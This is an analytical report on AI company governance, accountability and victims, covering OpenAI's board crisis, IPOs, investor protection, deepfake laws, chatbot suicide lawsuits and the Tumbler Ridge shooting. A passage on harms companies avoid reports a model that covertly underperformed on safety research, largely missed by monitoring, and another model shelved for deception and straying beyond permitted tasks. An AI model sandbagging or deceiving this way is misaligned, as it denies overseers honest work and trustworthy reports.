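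The public's loss is harder to describe. Helen Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, he misled directors who had no money at stake and were supposed to supervise him for everyone else's benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Fortune that the board's charter had conflicted with the capital, and "the capital won". That leaves out the employees' loyalty to Altman and their anger at a board that explained very little. Still, the episode showed that the board could not use its most important power against the wishes of the staff and the main backer. No one can quantify the public's loss, which depends on whether the board would have used that power well.

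### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused, and said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

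OpenAI's former employees have come closer than anyone else in its history to the position of Enron's retirees. But Altman apologised within days and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause that would have allowed it to, and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company. This cost it almost nothing, and it left the former employees with no lost savings to describe to Congress. Enron could not have done the same because it was bankrupt. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can usually afford to satisfy a small group of angry people, so its crises may produce few lasting victims while it stays rich.

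The agreements also affected everyone who might have wanted to know what former employees thought about OpenAI's safety, and who had no idea what they were missing. Some insiders eventually spoke, including Toner and William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, who testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. The agreements became an argument for laws protecting whistleblowers. The witnesses were worth hearing whether or not they had lost money, but an insider's warning differs in kind from Janice Farmer's account of sitting in the dark to save electricity.

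### What the charity gave up

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed turning this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares.

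Former employees, charities and Elon Musk objected to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had the power to challenge the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and both attorneys general accepted the final terms that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint the company's board. A safety committee at the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions.

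Some of the objectors still think the public got a bad deal. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) complained that no independent appraiser had confirmed that 26% was a fair price for what the charity gave up. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. California's attorney general has confirmed to them that an investigation of OpenAI is continuing.

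CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's value in June 2026 as $852 billion, so each percentage point of the company was worth about $8.5 billion. If the charity's fair share had been 36%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would have lost $85 billion. That is nearly half of what WorldCom's shareholders lost, but less than $11 for each of the world's eight billion people. The charity may instead have gained from the deal, since its stake would be worth far less if OpenAI had been unable to attract investors.

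This is the clearest case in which officials took the place of victims. The attorneys general had a legal duty to protect the charity's assets, and OpenAI could not safely go ahead without them, so they won concessions even though no member of the public could show a loss. But they had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic, Google and Meta have always been for-profit companies, so an attorney general could not have used charity law against their decisions in the same way.

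### The donor who sued

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and others had broken a promise to run it as a charity. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the claim at $150 billion, almost 4,000 times what he had given. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

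Musk fits the definition of an identifiable victim because he could say what he had given, when he gave it and who he thought had betrayed him. But he also owned a competing AI company, and few voters would feel sorry for the richest person in the world. In his Fortune article, Gadinis wrote that the better question was whether "the rest of us" had been wronged. He wants courts to examine how companies make decisions about safety, as they already examine how boards decide to sell a company. Courts would ask whether the company had taken expert advice, made particular executives responsible and reported its own audits to an independent committee. A court can do this only if somebody with the right to sue brings a case, and most people do not have that right.

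### Why humanity cannot sue

If a grandfather leaves money in trust for his granddaughter and the trustee steals it, she can sue. But a charity serves a purpose or a large and changing group, and the law does not let each person in that group sue. In California, the people who can sue over a misuse of charitable assets are mainly the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general or someone the attorney general authorises. Without these limits, charities might spend much of their money defending themselves against lawsuits from strangers. But the limits leave enforcement dependent on the attorney general, an elected official with many other duties.

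A public benefit corporation gives the public even less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, describes the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance this against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to do so. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the 3 December closing price of $121.04, reported in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), $2 million worth is about 16,500 shares. Even these shareholders would find it hard to win, because the company has wide leeway in how it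 measures its benefit to society, according to experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

To sue in federal court, a person must also have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can put right. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in 2021, in a case against the credit agency TransUnion, which had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages. It refused the other 6,332 because their false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the risk that somebody might see them was not enough.

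People who live through an AI near miss are in much the same position as the 6,332. A company's carelessness may have endangered them, but if nothing happened they have no damages to claim. People can sometimes sue to stop a future danger, but the Court said in 2013 that the injury must be "certainly impending", and an AI catastrophe with a probability of a few per cent would not qualify.

Federal courts care more about whether a harm has already occurred than whether it is concentrated. Billions of people share the harm from climate change, but in 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because the state was losing coastal land to rising seas. State courts can set looser rules on who can sue, and Congress can invite anyone to testify.

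Even without legal obstacles, humanity could not easily speak as a single victim. Some of the people who would benefit most from caution have not been born. Caution would hurt other people, such as a patient waiting for a drug that researchers could find sooner with a better model. Enron's retirees all wanted their savings back, but people disagree about whether AI companies should go faster or slower.

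### Harms that a company avoids

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

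This was a failure in developing the model, but OpenAI's decision to hold it back looks like governance working. If the model was dangerous, some people are better off because OpenAI held it back. They cannot know who they are, so they are unlikely to thank OpenAI or ask Congress to make other companies do the same. But customers who wanted a better model and investors who wanted the revenue can see what they lost. Avoiding a harm therefore tends to create a group of people who oppose caution.

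This can change if people see the same harm happen somewhere else. Thalidomide's victims abroad showed Americans what Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration reviewer who had refused to approve the drug, had spared them. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August 1962, two months before Congress strengthened the drug law. There is no such comparison for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI withheld it from everyone. People can cite that decision as proof that voluntary testing works or as proof of how dangerous the models have become, depending on whether they trust the companies.

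Another failure that OpenAI disclosed has an even less visible loser. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. The harm actually occurred, because the work suffered, but the immediate loser was OpenAI. People outside the company would be worse off only if the missing research would have prevented a later accident.

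In both cases, much of what the public knows came from the company. Punishing companies for what they disclose would give them a reason to publish less. A disclosed failure without victims may therefore better support a law requiring every developer to report its test results than one penalising a particular company.

### What a stock market listing changes

Until 2026 the main frontier AI developers were either private companies or small parts of very large listed ones, so ordinary savers had little direct exposure to a scandal at any of them. This changed in June, when SpaceX, which had taken over Musk's AI company xAI in February, raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public. OpenAI sent regulators a confidential draft filing for its own share sale that month. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the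 company had made no final decision about timing. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), which would be as much as $16 billion. These investors have money at stake but almost no say in how the company behaves. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warned in its filing that public shareholders generally "will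 not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If the company's governance fails, they can sell their shares or sue, but they can't replace the directors.

Many more people will own Anthropic through index funds, which buy the companies on a published list. The Nasdaq-100 used to keep newly listed companies out for months, but it now admits the largest after 15 trading days. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic will join on 21 December. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion track the index, and they may have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Savers whose retirement accounts follow the S&P 500 will wait longer. Terzo (2026), in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, pointed out that one of that index's rules could keep Anthropic out for at least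 12 months.

### From a hidden failure to a retirement account

Suppose a listed AI company discovers that its best-selling model can get around the restrictions that customers rely on. Its executives hide the test results and tell investors that the model has passed every safety check. The share price stays high, so small investors keep buying at that price, and index funds buy automatically. Eventually an employee leaks the results or the model causes an accident. Customers cancel contracts, regulators start asking questions and the share price falls. Whoever owns the shares that day bears the loss, while anyone who sold earlier, possibly including the executives, keeps the money.

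How much each person loses depends mostly on how they came to own the shares. If index funds with $800 billion buy $6 billion of Anthropic, the stock will make up about 0.75% of each fund. The table applies that proportion to a company whose shares fall by 80%, roughly what Enron's had lost by late October 2001. The other holdings in the table are hypothetical.

| Who | Amount in the company's shares | Loss |
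|---|---|---|
| Saver with $100,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund | $750 | $600 |
| Small investor who bought shares directly | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Employee with much of their wealth in shares | $2 million | $1.6 million |

The saver's fund would lose 0.6% of its value, less than it can lose on an ordinary bad day, whereas Farmer lost almost all of her savings. Index funds spread the losses from a failure across so many people that shareholders become the kind of latent group Olson described. Tiarsmith (2026) claimed in *Millions of 401(k) Holders Could Be Forced to Buy Anthropic Stock* that forced buying of SpaceX shares had cost retirement accounts $500 million. Even if that's right, it is only $100 each for five million savers. The employee comes much closer to Farmer in the share of their wealth at risk, but voters may have less sympathy for someone who still has $400,000 in shares.

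A failure could hurt savers far more if it spread to other companies. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) estimated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If a scandal left it unable to pay, its suppliers would lose expected sales, and investors might doubt other AI companies' claims about their models. If the Nasdaq-100 fell by 30%, the saver in the table would lose $30,000. That would be much more like July 2002, when a falling market pushed the Senate to act.

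AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A saver with $100,000 in a fund tracking the Nasdaq Composite would have lost about $12,000 between the record and 5 November, twenty times the loss in the first row of the table.

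But the fall did not come from a governance crisis at a frontier AI developer. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed it to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Investors who had misjudged any of these had nobody in particular to blame. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the opening price of $111.50 on 19 November and sold at the close on 25 November also lost more than a quarter of their money, although the shares then rose past $120 within about a week. Large losses are less useful to a reformer when no company has lied. In 2002, senators had both a falling market and two companies that had lied about their accounts.

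### Which rules already protect investors

Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, it has to follow the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, including the rules on certifying accounts and on independent audit committees. Newly listed companies get extra time to comply with section 404, so Anthropic will probably not have to report on its internal controls until early 2028. These controls cover financial reporting, so an auditor will check how Anthropic counts its revenue, but section 404 does not require anyone to check how the company decides whether a model is safe to release.

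Investors can also sue over false statements. People who bought shares under a misleading prospectus can often recover losses without proving intent to deceive. For later statements, investors usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, under which they must show that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly about something a reasonable investor would think important, and that they lost money because of it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. Executives who falsely say that a model passed its safety tests clearly risk liability, but if they say nothing about the tests, investors may have no case unless some other rule required the company to disclose them.

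Since 2023 a listed company has had four business days to report a cyberattack once it decides that the attack would matter to investors. No rule specifically requires the same for AI incidents. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, proposed a similar duty to report serious AI incidents, including failures that affect a whole model and important changes to safety guardrails. They also wanted private companies that raise huge sums to follow the same disclosure rules as listed ones, which would have covered OpenAI in 2023.

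An investor who has lost $8,000 gains little from a right to sue if a lawyer would charge more than that. American law allows class actions, in which one lawyer represents thousands of investors for a share of what they win, so the investors don't have to organize themselves, which Olson thought they would not do. SpaceX's rules ban class actions and send shareholders' disputes to arbitration or a Texas business court, as described in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers expect someone to challenge the rules in court. If the rules survive and other AI companies copy them, small investors may find it harder to recover losses privately, which could give them more reason to complain to Congress.

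Some people have started to speak for these investors before they lose anything. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's listing because of "troubling gaps" in its books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*, but SpaceX listed anyway. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition first fought OpenAI over what it owed the public as a charity. By July 2026 they were asking the SEC to pause or put conditions on OpenAI's listing because "ordinary investors" would suffer if the charity's duties clashed with shareholders' returns. The SEC has a duty to protect investors but no general duty to protect humanity, so it makes sense for campaigners to describe the same problem as a danger to investors.

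### Would investors' losses make AI safer?

Stock market listings weaken claim B, because a scandal at Anthropic could now cost many voters money. But people who lose money on shares would mostly ask for honest information and fair prices, and they could get both without reducing the danger to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026) made a similar point about Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The filing lists catastrophe, lost jobs and AI systems that escape control as risks to the company. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to other people.

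Limited liability makes the problem worse, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid. In an invented example, a company worth $1.6 trillion is considering a project with a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. Otherwise, the project would add $100 billion to the company's value. Shareholders would expect to gain about $83 billion, while the rest of the world would expect to lose $500 billion. If the company disclosed all of this in its prospectus, it would not be defrauding its investors, and those who cared only about the value of their shares would still want it to go ahead.

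An index fund investor, who owns a small piece of nearly every company, would suffer from $50 trillion of damage to the economy, so their interests are closer to the public's than those of someone who owns only the AI company. But the fund's shares cannot decide the outcome at Anthropic, and the fund may not vote to protect the wider economy even at companies where it has more influence.

Shareholders' interests can conflict with safety. Shelving a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra costs a company revenue, and once OpenAI has public shareholders, some of them may see a decision like that as the governance failure. Aguilar and Bracy listed the Foundation's authority over safety among the things investors should know, because its directors must put the mission ahead of the share price.

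Boeing's history shows both the limits of investor protection and when it can help. Two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, and the SEC planned to pass the money to harmed investors. The penalty did not fix the aircraft's software, which was the job of aviation regulators. But shareholders separately sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the 2021 settlement included a promise to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Delaware's Supreme Court had set a precedent for such suits in 2019, when it let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell for failing to monitor food safety after contaminated products killed three people.

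These lawsuits could give AI companies' directors a reason to take safety more seriously, but both followed deaths. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act is a better precedent for investor protection that helps outsiders before a disaster. It grew out of an inquiry into companies' accounts and banned bribery itself. If an investigation into whether an AI company had lied to shareholders about its safety tests uncovered conduct that few people were willing to defend, Congress could similarly ban that conduct as well as the lie.

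## AI harms with named victims and the laws that followed

AI companies' products have already harmed identifiable people. Schoolgirls have found fake nude pictures of themselves on classmates' phones, and parents have learned after a child's death how much the child had confided in a chatbot. If a lack of concentrated victims were the only obstacle to AI reform, these cases should have led to laws. Some have, but most of those laws regulate the product that caused the harm, not how the company is governed.

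### Two teenagers and the Take It Down Act

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old from Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photos of her and her friends into nude ones and shared them on Snapchat. Her mother could not get Snapchat to delete them, and they stayed up for about nine months, until the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, contacted the company. The same month that Berry's classmate shared the images, Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her New Jersey high school had made similar pictures of girls there.

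Both teenagers campaigned for a federal law. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024, and the Senate passed it without opposition that December. Congressional leaders then added it to a year-end spending bill, which collapsed for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. The sponsors reintroduced the act in January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 13 February, again without opposition. Melania Trump backed the bill and invited Berry to her husband's address to Congress in March. The House approved it 409 to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

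The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a request process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

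Berry had a simpler request than Enron's retirees. She wanted platforms to have to take the pictures down, which Congress could require in a short bill. Deleting images on request costs a large platform little, and Meta, Google and Snap supported the Act. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material rather than take the time to check each complaint, but almost nobody in Congress wanted to vote against the teenagers' bill for that reason.

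The duty to remove images falls on platforms, so it does not stop an AI company from offering a tool that makes them. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and some children in photographs. xAI had decided which requests Grok would carry out, and it restricted the feature only after an international outcry. On 13 January the Senate passed a bill to let victims sue people who make or share such images. The Senate Judiciary Committee later approved another bill, which would make platforms remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Both bills mainly address the images and the people who spread them.

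### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024. For months he had been talking, sometimes sexually, with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional or famous characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed their technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

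Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

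Both families blamed decisions inside the companies as well as the chatbots. The Raines alleged that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its GPT-4o model to about a week to launch before a Google product, and had later loosened the model's instructions on conversations about suicide. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had left Google because Google thought their chatbot was too risky to release. Her case settled before a trial could test that claim. Settlements give families money and spare them years in court, but they keep evidence about how companies make decisions out of public view.

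### What the parents won

On 16 September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. A Texas mother whose son had survived but needed residential care also testified. Raine called on OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Like Janice Farmer in 2001, the parents wanted to spare other families what had happened to theirs.

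Six weeks later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. A company could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide. The next day Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots.

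The GUARD Act has not become law. Other senators have introduced rival bills, including one from John Curtis and Adam Schiff (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026) and one from Andy Kim and Jon Husted (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Both have a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, so the parents evidently reached both parties. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

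California moved faster. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The bill had already passed the state Senate once when the Raines filed their suit, about two weeks before the final votes in September. The Assembly passed it 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

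SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and they must publish that procedure on their websites. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

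Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. He worried that AB 1064 might amount to a ban on minors using such tools. Technology companies had fought the bill hard. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, preferred it to SB 243 and had withdrawn support from SB 243 because late amendments weakened it. Both bills responded to the same deaths, so the deaths can't explain why only the milder one became law.

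Other states have followed. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in state legislatures. According to *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (Tech Times, 2026), New York's legislature voted unanimously in June 2026 to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

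### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, and 27 other people were injured. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone, and she opened a second one.

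OpenAI has admitted the main facts. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company considered alerting the police and decided not to. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, quotes the company's policy of alerting police only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. That concern is reasonable, since most people who write about violence never commit any. In a letter dated 23 April, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

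Accounts differ on who decided not to call the police. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that the staff debated whether to call and decided against it. But a complaint filed for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker badly injured, alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose only to close the account (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that Altman was among those who overruled the team.

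If these allegations are true, Tumbler Ridge was a governance crisis with concentrated victims, and claim B is false as a general statement. OpenAI's own account largely supports this conclusion, since the company had information about a dangerous user, applied a threshold it had set for itself and kept the matter private. The families who lost children know which company made that decision. By September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, had filed complaints alleging that executives put OpenAI's public image ahead of public safety, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026).

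It's harder to show that the decision caused the deaths. British Columbia claims that one call to the police could have prevented them (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But the police had already visited the attacker's home several times about her mental health, and had seized guns there and later returned them. In October US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. A warning from OpenAI might have led officers to search the house again, or they might have treated it as one more report about a troubled teenager. The chat records would help a court to judge, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

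### Canada's response

Canadian ministers met OpenAI within weeks of the attack. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said afterwards that the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so quickly. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wanted a national rule on when an AI company must tell the police about a user.

On 10 June, four months after the shooting, the government introduced Bill C-34. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce the risk of their chatbots communicating harmful content, and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Robert Diab, a law professor, told the news agency that these duties would also make it easier to take AI companies to court. Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, and in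 September she also asked for changes to the Criminal Code.

Canada was trying to regulate online harm before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A 2024 bill would have created a Digital Safety Commission and put duties on social media companies, but it lapsed before Parliament passed it. Bill C-34 revives the commission and also covers chatbots. The shooting probably made that addition more urgent, much as the elixir deaths led Congress to add a section on new drugs to a bill it had been debating for years.

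Since then, much of the debate has moved away from OpenAI's decision. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes an argument in the House of Commons over banning under-16s from social media, checking users' ages and leaving dozens of important details to later regulations. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee had one day of testimony left by early December and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass. MediaPolicy.ca expects the main fights to be about the age ban and the definition of online hate, neither of which has much to do with how an AI company decides whether to call the police.

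### Bereaved parents and a bill that keeps stalling

The Kids Online Safety Act is the best evidence that sympathetic victims aren't enough to get a law passed. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in February 2022. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require social media and other online platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders, sexual exploitation and compulsive use.

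Parents whose children had died after cyberbullying, online blackmail or buying drugs through social media lobbied for the Kids Online Safety Act for years. In January 2024 many of them held up photographs of their children at a Senate hearing, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stood up and apologised to them. The Senate passed the bill that July by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. The parents lobbied again in December without success, and the sponsors had to reintroduce the bill in 2025.

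The House passed a package of children's online safety measures in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Three other proposals advanced with it, and some of the four deal with AI chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-September, ABC News still listed children's internet safety among the causes that had repeatedly stalled in Congress.

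Congress considered this bill and the Take It Down Act in the same years, and both involved young victims and had sponsors from both parties. They differed most in who opposed them. Removing an image is a small task for a platform, but a duty of care could affect how it recommends videos and keeps users scrolling, which is how it earns money. Meta and Google's trade group fought the bill. Civil liberties groups feared that platforms would hide lawful discussion of sexuality or politics to avoid lawsuits, and House Republican leaders shared some of their free speech concerns. Members of Congress could cite these objections to vote no, or to avoid a vote, without appearing indifferent to the parents.

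### How far the laws reach into a company

The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Introduced | Votes | Time to signature | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | June 2024 | Senate unanimous, House 409–2 | 11 months | Publishing intimate images, and platforms' removal of them |
| SB 243 (California) | January 2025 | Assembly 59–1, Senate 33–3 | 8½ months | How companion chatbots treat minors and suicidal users |
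| GUARD Act (US) | October 2025 | Not law | Unsigned after 13 months | Minors' access to AI companions |
| Bill C-34 (Canada) | June 2026 | In committee | Unsigned after 6 months | Social media and chatbot companies' safety duties |
| Kids Online Safety Act (US) | February 2022 | Senate 91–3 in 2024, no House vote | Unsigned after almost 5 years | How platforms protect minors |

Neither of the two laws that passed changes how a company's board works or requires an executive to certify anything personally. SB 243 comes closest to regulating disclosure. It requires operators to publish their suicide procedures and, from July 2027, to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. A parent or journalist could use this information to see whether a company had a plan, but not whether managers had shortened a safety test or overruled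 the staff who ran it, as the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families allege.

The bills that would reach further have not passed. The version of the Kids Online Safety Act that the Senate approved in 2024 would have required large platforms to publish a yearly report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit, similar to what the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required for company accounts. Under Bill C-34, the new commission would review companies' safety plans, so an official could ask what staff should do when they find a threatening conversation. So far, victims have had the most success with rules that change one feature of a product at little cost to the company, though five measures are too few to prove a pattern and Bill C-34 is only six months old.

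Lawsuits have done more than legislation to expose how AI companies operate internally. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, the first such suit by a state, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If cases like this continue, courts can order companies to hand over internal messages and executives to testify under oath. The 1977 bribery law also came years after the first disclosures, so it may be too early to judge what the AI lawsuits will lead to.

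### Whether product victims help wider AI law

People who want broader AI regulation could hope that these families will help pass it. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) cites suicides linked to chatbots as evidence that AI companies should not vouch for their own safety, and proposes independent audits, an oversight body and personal certification by executives. Legislators can also learn from product harms how AI companies work, and a policy entrepreneur can use those harms to gain a public following. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their AI Risk Evaluation Act, which covers the most advanced models, less than two weeks after the parents testified. But the two senators had been working on AI since 2023, so the hearing may not have prompted the bill, which has not passed.

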